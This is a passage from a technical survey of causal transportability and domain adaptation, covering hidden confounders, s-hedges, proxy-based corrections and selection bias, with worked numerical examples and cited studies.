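Doubling the size of the circuit therefore requires at least eight times as many examples for the same guarantee. The size depends on which mechanisms the source data contain. A circuit of maximum, minimum and subtraction needs about 3,000 variables to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers below 1,000. If the source also contains the remainder after division, about 30 are enough. The researcher has to choose T in advance, and the algorithm provides no way to choose it.

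An earlier version of the work, from May 2025, covers several source domains. For a single-step prediction with K source domains and M features, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim bound the extra error by a term of order √(K · M · log M / n). Each additional source domain could help, but it also adds candidates to rule out with the target examples.

In simulations with ten possible values per variable, the algorithm matched a version given the true structure after about 15 labelled examples. When the examples also showed the intermediate steps, about five were enough. If the last step used an operation missing from the source data, the algorithm did no better than learning from target data alone. In that case, methods that simply pooled the source and target data typically assigned the correct answer a probability three to seven times lower than the algorithm did.

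Jalaldoust and Bareinboim also tested the algorithm on Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two digits. The source data contained operations such as maximum, minimum and remainder, but no example of a greatest common divisor. The algorithm nearly matched the version with known structure after about 20 target examples. A model trained only on target data was still noticeably worse after 1,000.

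All these tests use arithmetic or simulated data, and the theory assumes discrete variables and no hidden common causes. Trying every structure quickly becomes impractical as circuits grow. A neural network that approximates the search is faster, but it lost part of the advantage in both sets of tests.

A researcher with no labelled target examples can instead aim for the smallest worst-case error. In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) assume that the outcome's mechanism is the same in every domain, and they do not search for a graph. They look for the predictor that performs best under the least favourable target distribution consistent with the source data. Work on transporting causal effects still tends to start from a known graph. Felekis and colleagues give intervals for effects that have no exact transport formula, but they assume that both domains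 share a known graph and that the researcher knows which mechanisms differ.

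## When there are hidden common causes

A hidden common cause can make a prediction fail in a new domain even if the outcome's own mechanism stays the same.

Suppose that a hidden fair coin, L, influences both a feature X and the outcome Y, and that neither X nor Y affects the other. All three are 0 or 1. Y matches the coin 90% of the time in both domains. X matches it 90% of the time in the source domain but only 60% of the time in the target domain. If X is 1 in the source domain, the coin is 1 with probability 0.9, so

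P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

In the target domain, the same calculation gives

P*(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Y depends on the coin as before, but X now predicts the coin less accurately. A researcher who assumed that X causes Y and that the domain affects only X would have predicted no change and carried over 0.82. Unlabelled target data would not have revealed the mistake, because X is 1 half the time in both domains. In the correct graph, domain → X ← L → Y, X is a collider, so conditioning on it as a feature makes Y depend on the domain.

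The distribution of the hidden cause can also change. The last column of this table shows a target domain where the coin equals 1 in 80% of cases, and X and Y each match it 90% of the time.

| | Source | X matches the coin less often | The coin is 1 more often |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 0) | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 1) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
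| P(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

Neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) is invariant, so both standard corrections fail. In the last column, X is 1 in 74% of target records, and the true value of P*(Y = 1) is also 0.74. A researcher who estimated P*(Y = 1) from that 74% would get 0.65 by assuming covariate shift and 0.875 by assuming target shift.

### Two-headed arrows and grouped factors

In the diagrams of Pearl and Bareinboim, a two-headed arrow X ↔ Y stands for a set of unmeasured variables that affect both X and Y. D-separation works as before if one reads the arrow as X ← L → Y, where L is that set.

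The factorization becomes coarser. Instead of one factor for each variable, it has one for each group of variables that two-headed arrows connect. Suppose a drug (X) lowers a biomarker (Z), the biomarker affects survival (Y), and an unrecorded healthy lifestyle (L) makes people both more likely to take the drug and more likely to survive. The arrows are X → Z → Y and X ↔ Y, so the groups are {Z} and {X, Y}, and

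P(x, z, y) = P(z | x) · [Σ P(l) · P(x | l) · P(y | z, l)]

where the sum runs over lifestyles. The bracket equals P(x) · P(y | x, z), which we can estimate without knowing anyone's lifestyle. The drug appears in P(y | x, z) although it has no direct effect on survival, because taking it is a clue to lifestyle.

If the biomarker responds differently in the target domain, only P(z | x) changes. If doctors there prescribe differently, P(x) changes and P(y | x, z) normally does too, even though survival still depends on the biomarker and lifestyle in the same way. A changed mechanism can therefore alter the whole factor for its group, but not the factors for other groups.

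### An effect that no amount of data can settle

Hidden common causes can also prevent researchers from transporting the effect of a treatment. Pearl and Bareinboim give the smallest example, in which X is a treatment, Y is the outcome, and the arrows are X → Y, X ↔ Y and domain → Y. The effect is not transportable in this graph, but it would be if either the two-headed arrow or the domain node were removed. Without the two-headed arrow, the effect would equal P*(y | x), which can be estimated from target records. Without the domain node, the result of the source trial would apply unchanged.

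Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) prove this in *Transportability of Causal Effects* by constructing two models that produce the same data but different effects. In medical terms, let L be a hidden fair coin flip, and suppose that patients in both domains take a drug exactly when L is 1. Patients in the source domain recover only if they take the drug when L is 0 or go without it when L is 1. In the first model, the target domain has the opposite rule. In the second, everyone in the target domain recovers, whatever their treatment or the value of L.

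| Share of patients who recover | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source, patients choose | 0 | 0 |
| Source, everyone gets the drug | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Target, patients choose | 1 | 1 |
| Target, everyone gets the drug | 0.5 | 1 |

Unlimited source trials and target records would determine the first three rows exactly, and both models fit those rows. The models differ only over target patients who would normally refuse the drug, and none of the data show how the drug affects those patients. Even if a random tenth of outcomes were reversed in both models, they would still agree on all the data and disagree on the target effect, which would be 0.5 in one and 0.9 in the other. Choosing between them requires further information, such as a trial in the target domain.

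The data narrow the range of possible answers. Half of the target patients take the drug and everyone who takes it recovers, so at least half would recover if all of them took it. If 99% of patients already took the drug, their records would narrow that range to one percentage point.

The same problem can arise when no domain node points at the outcome. In the earlier cholesterol example, a hidden common cause of the drug and cholesterol would make the drug's effect on the disease non-transportable.

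### What the completeness theorems prove

Bareinboim and Pearl also provide an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and a question about an effect, then either returns a transport formula or reports failure. It works roughly as follows:

1. Discard variables that cannot affect the outcome. Split the rest into groups connected by two-headed arrows, ignoring arrows into the treatment.
2. For each group, check whether the treatment separates it from the domain nodes. If so, take its factor from source experiments.
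3. Otherwise, try to compute the factor from target observations alone, breaking the problem into smaller ones where possible.
4. If neither approach works for some group, stop and return the part of the graph responsible.

The part returned contains an s-hedge, which consists of two sets of variables, one inside the other, each connected by two-headed arrows. Both sets lead to the same variables on the way to the outcome. Only the larger set includes a treatment, and a domain node points into the smaller one. In the smallest example, the sets are {X, Y} and {Y}.

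Theorems about the algorithm state that it is sound and complete, so it fails only if no formula exists. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) states that the do-calculus, together with ordinary probability rules, is complete in the same sense. *Causal Transportability of Experiments on Controllable Subsets of Variables* (2013) extends completeness to cases where researchers can experiment on only some variables.

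*Symmetries and Causality* points out, for effects within one domain, that non-identifiability means only that two models with the same graph agree on some data distribution but not on the effect. The researcher's own distribution may still determine the effect. Because the standard is worst-case, an effect that fails the test may also be computable if the researcher knows, for example, that all relationships are linear.

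*Symmetries and Causality* also raises a reservation about some of the proofs. The problem comes from a criterion that Shpitser and Pearl published in 2006 for effects within one domain. It states that an effect is identifiable if and only if the graph contains no hedge, the one-domain version of an s-hedge, for the treatments in question or for any subset of them. *When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) shows that including subsets makes the criterion false. In his counterexample, the data determine the effect of setting two treatments together but not the effect of setting the second alone. A hedge exists for the second treatment, but setting the first as well removes the path that prevents identification. The correct criterion considers only hedges for the full set of treatments, and Shpitser confirms that the ID algorithm is sound and complete.

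*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability* repeats the faulty wording for s-hedges. Shpitser's counterexample also applies there, because identifying an effect within one domain is the special case of transport in which domain nodes point at every variable. *Symmetries and Causality* finds what appears to be the same error in Bareinboim and Pearl's 2014 extension to several sources with limited experiments. It adds that the 2014 paper's definition of the forbidden pattern is unclear, that one of its conditions would make the theorems false if taken literally, and that the appendix with the detailed proofs no longer seems to be online.

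These objections concern the proof that no formula exists when the algorithms fail, and do not affect the formulas the algorithms return. *Symmetries and Causality* rewrites the 2014 definition and sketches a proof that its own algorithm finds a formula exactly when the rewritten pattern is absent, but it describes that algorithm as only "likely" to be complete for this kind of transport. A researcher checking a diagram by hand should look for hedges involving all the treatments in question, because a hedge for only some of them does not prove that no formula exists.

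### What still carries over

Separating sets remain valid if the graph marks the hidden causes. Suppose that age affects exercise, exercise affects a disease, and unrecorded income affects both exercise and the disease. If two hospitals differ only in their patients' ages, age and exercise together form a separating set despite the hidden income variable, because age blocks the path from the domain to exercise.

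Now suppose the hospitals also differ in how much people of the same age and income exercise. Using exercise as a feature opens the path domain → exercise ↔ disease, and leaving it out keeps domain → exercise → disease open. So no set of features separates the domain from the disease, even though the domain has no arrow to the disease. Without hidden common causes, the direct causes of the disease would separate them.

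Some causal effects are also still computable. In the example with the drug, biomarker and lifestyle, suppose that half of the target patients have a healthy lifestyle, and that 80% of them take the drug, compared with 20% of the others. The biomarker falls in 60% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones. Survival is as follows:

| | Biomarker falls | Biomarker does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy lifestyle | 90% | 50% |
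| Other patients | 70% | 30% |

In the records, 70% of treated patients and 42% of untreated patients survive. The difference of 28 points exaggerates the benefit, because treated patients tend to have healthier lifestyles. Researchers can recover the true effect without measuring lifestyle by using the front-door formula:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(z | x) · Σ P*(y | x′, z) · P*(x′)

The outer sum runs over biomarker results and the inner one over treatments x′. Among patients whose biomarker falls, 86% of the treated and 74% of the untreated survive. Half of all patients take the drug, so the inner sum is 80%. Among patients whose biomarker does not fall, 46% of the treated and 34% of the untreated survive, so the inner sum is 40%. If everyone took the drug, 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 64% would survive. If nobody did, 48% would, so the true benefit is 16 points. Every term comes from target records,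 so the estimate is unaffected by how the source domain differs.

Other formulas need a source trial. Suppose the hidden cause links the drug to the biomarker instead of to survival, and the domains differ only in how survival depends on the biomarker. Then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z | do(x)) · P*(y | z)

We can estimate the step with the hidden common cause from the trial, and the step that differs between the source and target from the target records. If the same step had both problems, neither the trial nor the target records would be enough to estimate it.

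### Bounds on the error in the target domain

Even if the target distribution is not identifiable, researchers can still work out how badly a given model might perform. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* gives a method for finding the model's largest error over all target domains consistent with the source data and the selection diagram. The method needs no target data, but the researcher must know which variables have hidden common causes and which mechanisms may differ between domains.

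Hidden causes can take infinitely many forms, but for discrete variables the search can be finite. If X and Y are yes-or-no variables and X causes Y, a hidden cause can affect a unit only by setting X to 0 or 1 and by choosing how Y responds to X. Y can stay at 0, stay at 1, copy X or reverse it. Two values of X and four responses make eight combinations, so eight probabilities describe every possible model. The researcher maximizes the error over these probabilities, requiring them to reproduce the source data and keeping the shared mechanisms equal across domains.

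In one of the paper's examples, the outcome Y and a feature W have a hidden common cause. Y also has ten direct causes, and another feature, Z, copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms of W and the ten causes may change between domains. The table gives the error rates in two source domains and one possible target domain, and its last column gives the worst case that follows from the stated mechanisms.

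| Features used | Source 1 | Source 2 | One target | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% | 100% |
| Ten causes | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% | 10% |

W is useful in the source domains because it reveals the hidden cause, but in another domain it could indicate the opposite. Z can be wrong only when it copies W, so its error is at most 10%.

For larger problems, the paper uses neural networks and a gradient search. In this example, the search found a worst case of 90% for the first model and 5% for the third, both below the true maximum. The theory guarantees a tight upper limit only if the search finds the maximum, so a reported limit may be too low.

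The paper also trains models to minimize the worst-case error and tests them on coloured digits, again sorted into 0–4 and 5–9. Colour agreed with the label for 90% of images in one source domain and 80% in the other. If the link between colour and label could change arbitrarily, the estimated worst-case error was 95% for ordinary training, and 90% and 65% for two methods designed for changes of domain. It was 25% for the new method, the same as for a classifier trained on grey images. The new method had an advantage because its selection diagram specified that colour was unreliable.

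### Proxies for the hidden cause

If only the distribution of the hidden cause changes, other measurements may reveal the change. *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies* (Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the distribution of every observed variable given the hidden cause L stays the same, while P(L) may differ.

They start with the case where someone recorded L in the source domain but not in the target domain, as may happen with sensitive demographic information. P(X | L) is then invariant, so the researcher can apply the target-shift method to L instead of Y. In the coin example, X is 1 in 74% of target records, so 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.74, which gives P*(L = 1) = 0.8. The new predictions follow from

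P*(y | x) ∝ Σ P(y | x, l) · P(l | x) · P*(l) / P(l)

For X = 1, this gives the correct probability of 0.88. A researcher can repeat the correction for each new target domain without retraining any model.

If nobody ever recorded L, the method requires two more variables in the source data. One is a proxy, W, which depends on L and is independent of everything else given L. For example, the region where patients live might be a proxy for their income. The other is a concept, C, through which the features affect the outcome, such as a doctor's summary of the raw measurements. For discrete data, an eigenvalue calculation recovers how the proxy depends on L, and from that all the other distributions in the formula. The calculation does not determine which value of L is which, but the prediction is the same either way because it sums over all of them.

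L must be discrete, and its number of values must be known and no larger than that of X or W. Every value of L that occurs in the target domain must also occur in the source domain. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concede that researchers usually cannot test the assumptions about L, because L is hidden.

They tested the approach only on simulated data. In the hardest setting, L was 1 for 10% of source records and 90% of target records. The table gives the probability that each model ranks a random positive case in the target domain above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.50.

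| Model | Score in the target domain |
|---|---|
| Source model, no correction | 0.69 |
| Covariate-shift correction | 0.33 |
| Target-shift correction | 0.68 |
| Proxy and concept | 0.81 |
| Correction with L known in the source domain | 0.92 |
| Model trained on labelled target data | 0.92 |

The version with the proxy and concept used a neural network. A version based directly on the eigenvalue calculation did worse than making no correction when the proxy was this noisy.

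Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues (2024), in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, look for a "bridge function" h of the proxy whose average equals the average outcome for every value of L. The two averages then also agree for any mixture of those values, however common each value becomes, so the method does not need to recover L.

Suppose that a proxy W matches the hidden coin 80% of the time. In the source domain, W is 1 in 74% of records with X = 1 and 26% of records with X = 0, and Y is 1 in 82% and 18% of them. The bridge function must satisfy

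0.74 h(1) + 0.26 h(0) = 0.82

0.26 h(1) + 0.74 h(0) = 0.18

The solution is h(1) = 7/6 and h(0) = −1/6. Both values lie outside the range 0 to 1, but averaging them over W gives probabilities. If X matches the coin only 60% of the time in the target domain, W is 1 in 56% of records with X = 1. The prediction is then 0.56 × 7/6 − 0.44 × 1/6 = 0.58, which is correct. If the coin lands on 1 more often, the same function gives 0.88. Neither calculation uses L or any target outcomes.

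The two equations are enough here because X does not affect Y. If it does, each value of X needs its own bridge function, and there are too few equations. Tsai and colleagues therefore require either a concept, recorded in both domains, or several source domains in which L has different distributions. Both versions also require the proxy in the target domain, which the earlier method does not. However, the version with concepts works for a continuous L and does not require the number of values L has to be known.

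With several source domains and no concept, L must be discrete and have no more values than there are source domains. For a continuous L, Tsai and colleagues construct a case where a bridge function fits any chosen number of source domains perfectly but fails in the next one. In their experiments, however, two source domains were enough for useful predictions with a continuous L, and their approach outperformed methods that recover the hidden cause explicitly.

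A proxy may also fail to distinguish some values of L. For example, region cannot distinguish two income groups that live in the same regions in the same proportions. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) treats such values as one class and proves that a robust predictor is still identifiable if the mixtures of classes vary enough across domains. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, its method had smaller squared errors than earlier methods. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) uses proxies to transfer the effect of an intervention instead of a prediction.

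### Separating the inference from its use

Without proxies, researchers can still make use of the two steps in any prediction that involves a hidden cause:

P(y | x) = Σ P(l | x) · P(y | x, l)

In *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim call the first factor abduction, which infers the hidden cause from the features, and the second deduction, which predicts the outcome from both. They assume that abduction may change between domains but deduction does not. In one of their examples, panels of people answer moral questions. Each panel attracts different people, so the mix of values among those answering a given question varies by panel, but a person with given values would give the same answer in any panel.

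Source data determine the sum but not the two factors. In the coin example, 0.82 could be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or it could be 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 if the outcome always matches the hidden cause. If the probability that L is 1 given X = 1 then falls to 0.6, the first pair of factors gives 0.58 and the second gives 0.60. The method therefore searches for the predictor with the best worst-case performance across all pairs that fit the source data.

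To keep the search manageable, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim start from a pretrained neural network that converts each input into a list of numbers. They assume that both factors are simple functions of these numbers. A linear operation they call a transplant then changes the information used for abduction without changing the information used for deduction. With K source domains and r values of the hidden cause, this operation can exist only if the list has at least (K + 2)r numbers. Three panels and 27 combinations of moral values therefore require at least 135 numbers.

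They prove that the resulting model has the smallest possible worst-case error over the target domains that their assumptions allow. The proof requires unlimited source data, a perfect search, a yes-or-no outcome and finitely many possible inputs. It also requires that every transplanted list of numbers correspond to an input that can occur in the new domain. The researcher can check this last condition between source domains but not for the target domain, because it has no data.

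On coloured digits where the link between colour and label was reversed in the target domain, the method reached 76% accuracy, while six other methods reached about 10%. This is close to the grey-image classifier's 75% in the earlier experiment, so the method had apparently learned to ignore colour. On two standard collections of photographs and drawings, where Jalaldoust and Bareinboim expect invariant deduction to hold only approximately, its accuracy was merely competitive with that of existing methods.

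## When samples are not random

Even with the correct graph and no hidden common causes, the causal direction can mislead a researcher about what carries over if the variables under study affect who enters the data. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a disease causes symptoms and the severity of those symptoms affects how likely people are to reach a clinic.

The graph needs an inclusion variable, R, which is 1 for the people the clinic admits:

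disease (Y) → symptom (X) → R ← domain

The domain node points to R because clinics differ in whom they admit. The disease is equally common in the population around each clinic and produces symptoms in the same way.

Every record in a clinic has R = 1, so every frequency in its data is conditional on R = 1. The symptom X blocks the path from the disease Y to R, so P(Y | X, R = 1) = P(Y | X). But among people with the same disease status, those with the symptom are more likely to be admitted, so P(X | Y, R = 1) depends on the admission rule. From the arrow from Y to X alone, one would expect P(X | Y) to be stable and P(Y | X) to change.

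### The clinic in numbers

Suppose that 10% of the population has the disease, and that the symptom occurs in 80% of the sick and 10% of the well. The clinic admits 90% of people with the symptom and 20% of people without it. Out of 1,000 people, it admits 319:

| | In the population | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, with the symptom | 80 | 72 |
| Sick, without it | 20 | 4 |
| Well, with the symptom | 90 | 81 |
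| Well, without it | 810 | 162 |

In the clinic, 48% of patients have the symptom and 24% are sick. Among patients with the symptom, 72 of 153 (47%) are sick, the same proportion as in the population. But the symptom now occurs in 95% of the sick and 33% of the well.

Now suppose a researcher has trained a model on a random sample of the population and has only unlabelled records from the clinic. Because the disease causes the symptom, the researcher assumes target shift and solves 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.48. This gives q = 0.54, more than twice the true frequency. The corrected probability of disease given the symptom is then 0.90, whereas the uncorrected model would have given the right value, 0.47.

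In this example, the augmented graph of Zhang and colleagues has an arrow from symptom to disease. The arrow correctly describes which distribution changes between clinics, but it does not mean that relieving the symptom cures the disease.

### Selection on the outcome, or on both

In a case-control study, researchers sample sick and well people at different rates, usually because the disease is rare. R is then an effect of Y, and Y blocks the path between R and the symptom, so P(X | Y) is invariant and a target-shift correction is right. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) lists case-control balance as an example of "prevalence shift", another name for target shift.

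The next table compares the clinic with a case-control study that includes every sick person and one in nine healthy people. The last column shows the same kind of study on the clinic's patients, so inclusion depends on both variables.

| | Population | Selected on symptom | Selected on disease | Selected on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| P(Y = 1) | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
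| P(X = 1 given Y = 1) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 0) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Same, assuming covariate shift | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Same, assuming target shift | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.998 |

In the last column, neither P(Y | X) nor P(X | Y) matches the population, and both corrections fail.

The odds ratio is the same in all four columns, with the odds of disease 36 times as high with the symptom as without it. It doesn't change because each person's chance of inclusion is a factor for the symptom multiplied by a factor for the disease. If a clinic made a special effort to admit people who had both, the odds ratio would change too. An odds ratio also does not give any patient's probability of disease.

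### How inclusion creates associations

When two variables both affect inclusion, R is a collider, and selecting on it can make unrelated variables dependent. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain et al., 2025) describes a well-known case in which early analyses of observational data from the Women's Health Initiative suggested that combined hormone therapy protected women against coronary heart disease and stroke. The randomized trial in the same project found an increased risk. Many women in the observational data had started the therapy before they enrolled, and those who had suffered an early adverse event were less likely to enter the treatment group.

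Suppose that the therapy has no effect and that 10% of all women have an early event. If half of the treated women with an event never enter the study, only 5.3% of the treated women in the study will have had one. The therapy then seems to cut the risk almost in half.

Selection on the outcome alone can also distort an existing association. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that if X causes Y, then Y is a collider between X and Y's background factor, and R is a descendant of Y. In the earlier job-training example, high earners report their earnings more often, so untrained people who report are likely to have other advantages, such as talent or luck. This makes training look less useful in some comparisons.

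Randomly assigning the treatment does not correct for selective enrolment. *When Selection Meets Intervention* (2025) gives the examples of drug trials, which usually enrol people who have the disease, and app experiments, which include only existing users. It shows that methods for learning causal graphs from experiments give wrong results if they do not account for this selection.

### When a selected sample is enough

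Bareinboim and colleagues show that a population's P(y | x) can be recovered from a selected sample with no other data if and only if X d-separates Y from R. When this condition holds, P(y | x) equals P(y | x, R = 1). Otherwise, no method can recover P(y | x) in every model that fits the graph, however large the sample.

Their proof for selection on the outcome uses two models. In the first, X and Y are independent fair coins, and a record enters the data with probability 0.9 if Y = 1 and 0.3 if Y = 0 (any two different probabilities would do). Among the selected records, Y is 1 in 75% of cases, whatever the value of X. In the second model, X is still a fair coin independent of Y, but Y is 1 with probability 0.75 and every record enters the data. The two samples have the same distribution, but P(Y = 1 | X) is 0.5 in the first population and 0.75 in the second.

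Unlabelled features from the population would not separate these two models either. Target-shift methods exclude such cases by assuming linear independence.

The condition can also fail when neither X nor Y affects inclusion. Suppose that age affects both exercise and inclusion, while income affects both exercise and a disease. A model that predicts the disease from exercise alone conditions on a collider, which opens the path

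R ← age → exercise ← income → disease

Adding age to the features blocks the path again. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) states the same rule for predictive models: the best model for a selected sample generalizes to the full population if its features d-separate the outcome from inclusion in the sample.

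Even when P(Y | X) passes the test, other quantities estimated from the same sample can be biased. The clinic's records give the right probability of disease for each patient, but the 24% of patients who are sick overstates the share in the population. Correcting it requires outside data on how common the symptom is in the population. With P(X = 1) = 0.17, the clinic's probabilities average to the correct 10%.

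### What outside data can add

If X alone does not separate Y from R, it may do so together with other variables C. Bareinboim and colleagues show that

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c, R = 1) · P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the values of C. The selected sample supplies the first factor, and data from the whole population supply the second.

Suppose a hospital's records include too many old patients, and the model uses only a test result. Among people with a positive test, 84% of those over 65 and 47% of the younger ones have the disease. In the records, 90% of those who test positive are over 65, so the probability of disease after a positive test appears to be 0.80. If in fact 36% of people who test positive are over 65, the formula gives 0.36 × 0.84 + 0.64 × 0.47 = 0.60.

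An ordinary census of ages would not supply that 36%, because the formula requires ages and test results for the same people. Bareinboim and colleagues' formula for the effect of an intervention uses P(c) instead of P(c | x), so a census can be enough if C also meets their conditions for removing confounding.

Knowing how common the outcome is in the population can also help correct for a non-random sample. Suppose half of all workers receive training, and 60% of trained and 40% of untrained workers have high earnings. If 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners answer a survey, 75% of trained respondents and 57% of untrained ones have high earnings. Only earnings affect who answers, so 60% of high earners and 40% of low earners in the survey have had training, the same as in the population. If tax records show that half of all workers have high earnings, Bayes' rule recovers the true rates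 of high earnings, 60% for trained workers and 40% for untrained ones.

Assumptions about the shape of the distributions can sometimes replace outside data. If a register lists only people taller than 180 cm, but heights are known to follow a bell curve, the shape of the upper tail determines the rest of the curve. In *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026) prove a result of this kind for average treatment effects. Their work is motivated partly by biobanks, whose volunteers tend to be healthier and better off than the population. The result applies to strict cut-offs and densities whose logarithms are polynomials, provided that there is no hidden confounding and that everyone had some chance of each treatment. The estimated effect then depends on extrapolating to people who never appear in the data, where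 an error in the assumed shape would be hard to notice.

### Spurious correlations in training data

Selection can make an irrelevant feature look informative. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, imagine a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. Suppose that half the films in every genre are good. Romantic comedies get that many reviews regardless of quality, but only 80% of good horror films and 20% of bad ones do. Then 80% of the horror films in the dataset are good, compared with half of the romantic comedies. A model trained on this dataset to predict ratings from review text may learn to associate the word "zombie" with good films, and will then overrate bad horror films when it is used on all films.

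Veitch and colleagues want predictions that would stay the same if the genre had been different and everything else had not. They call this counterfactual invariance. Nobody can observe the same review in two genres, so they train models to satisfy an independence condition that the property implies. The right condition depends on the graph:

- If the outcome causes the text, as a film's rating does, predictions must be independent of genre among films with the same rating.
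- If the text causes the outcome, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, the same condition applies to a purely spurious correlation that comes from selection.
- If the text causes the outcome and the correlation comes from a hidden common cause, predictions must be independent of the irrelevant attribute overall.

In the film example, a model that rated every film correctly would call 80% of the horror films in the dataset good, but only half of the romantic comedies. It would satisfy the first condition but violate the last, so a researcher who enforced overall independence would penalize the model for correct ratings.

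Veitch and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, the invariant model with the lowest error in the source domain is also the best invariant model in the target domain, although a model that is not invariant can still be better. The two domains may differ in selection or confounding, but P(Y) must be the same in both.

They tested this by selecting Amazon reviews so that a product's category was correlated with its star rating, then changing the correlation in the test data. With ordinary training, accuracy fell sharply as the correlation reversed. Enforcing the correct condition made accuracy more stable, but somewhat lower on data that resembled the training set. Enforcing the wrong one made predictions more sensitive to swapping positive and negative adjectives, which should not affect the category.

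Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) shows that satisfying them does not limit how far a model can depart from invariance. The method also requires someone to name the irrelevant attribute and record it.

### Stress tests for data sources

Datasets often record where each example came from. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, study models that detect mentions of drug abuse in clinical notes from two sites. If one site chose notes likely to mention drug abuse, a model can learn to recognize that site's writing style and treat it as evidence of drug abuse. Its predictions will be too high when the site starts sending ordinary notes. Tan and colleagues call such a change "provenance shift". Their graph treats the site as a common cause of the text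 and the outcome, but in this example the sites differ in how often their notes mention drug abuse because sampling depends on both site and outcome.

Their software resamples existing data to vary the link between source and outcome. In the main test, the outcome occurred in about 20% of training records from one source and 80% from the other, and these shares were reversed in the test data. The table gives each model's accuracy on the combination of source and outcome where it did worst.

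| Training method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% |
| Repeating records from rare combinations | 87% | 47% | 58% |
| Discarding records from common combinations | 87% | 47% | 61% |
| LISA, the best other method on average | 87% | 42% | 56% |

Of the 18 methods that Tan and colleagues compared, the two simplest, which remove the correlation from the training data, had the highest average accuracy. Most of the methods designed to learn invariant features barely improved on ordinary training. But resampling is far from a complete solution, since its 47% is worse than guessing.

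Accuracy after the change varied almost linearly with the strength of the link between source and outcome in the test data (R² between 0.86 and 0.97). Accuracy on data like the training set did not reliably predict it. A hospital could therefore run the stress test before installing a model to estimate its likely accuracy at each strength of the link. The hospital would still need some labelled records from the target domain to know which strength applies. The tests cover only two sources and yes-or-no outcomes, with the overall frequency of the outcome held fixed.

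### Checks that can reveal selection

A standard test on held-out records will not reveal selection, because those records entered the data in the same way. A model trained on the case-control data above gives people with the symptom an 89% probability of disease. In held-out case-control data, 89% of them have the disease, but in the population only 47% do. Pfohl and colleagues show that comparisons between subgroups can mislead for the same reason. If only the outcome affects inclusion, people with the same score can still have the same risk in every subgroup, although that risk differs from the score. If both the outcome and subgroup affect inclusion, the risk at a given score can also differ between subgroups.

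The independences within one sample occasionally reveal selection. Suppose four unrelated traits are arranged in a ring, and people are more likely to enter the data when neighbouring traits match. In the data, each trait is then dependent on its neighbours but independent of the opposite trait once both neighbours are known. No causal graph of the four traits produces this pattern without selection. *Transfer Learning for Performance Modeling of Configurable Systems* (2019) searched for such patterns in software performance data and in most cases found none. This is only weak evidence against selection, because many kinds of selection, including the clinic's, leave no such pattern.

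Selection and hidden common causes are easier to tell apart with data from several domains. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* proves that, in general, a change in a selection rule alters the observed mechanisms of every variable that directly or indirectly affects inclusion. A change in a hidden common cause alters only the mechanisms of the variables it directly affects. With data on only the disease Y and the symptom X, the two look alike because either change alters both P(Y) and P(X | Y). But if age affects the disease, a new admission rule also changes the distribution of recorded ages, while a change in a hidden common cause of disease and symptom does not.

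The paper's algorithm looks for mechanisms that repeatedly change together across domains. In measurements of proteins in immune cells, the researchers created selection by keeping only cells with high levels of one protein, then hid that protein from the algorithm. The algorithm detected the selection and found six of the protein's eight ancestors. It needs many domains, changes that are otherwise rare and independent, and a causal graph. According to *Causal Discovery Under Hard Selection Bias* (2026), few methods can learn a causal graph from selected data, and the existing ones need restrictive assumptions or special kinds of data.

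If a randomized trial covers the same kinds of patients, researchers can compare its results with the observational data. A difference shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause, so Demirel and colleagues examine where the difference is largest. If a hidden variable affects who gets treated, the difference should be largest among patients whose treatment is hard to predict from their records, whereas if it affects who enters the study, the difference should be largest where inclusion is hard to predict. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no hidden variable and a trial without selection problems of its own. Measuring how predictable inclusion is also requires some data on people who were left out.

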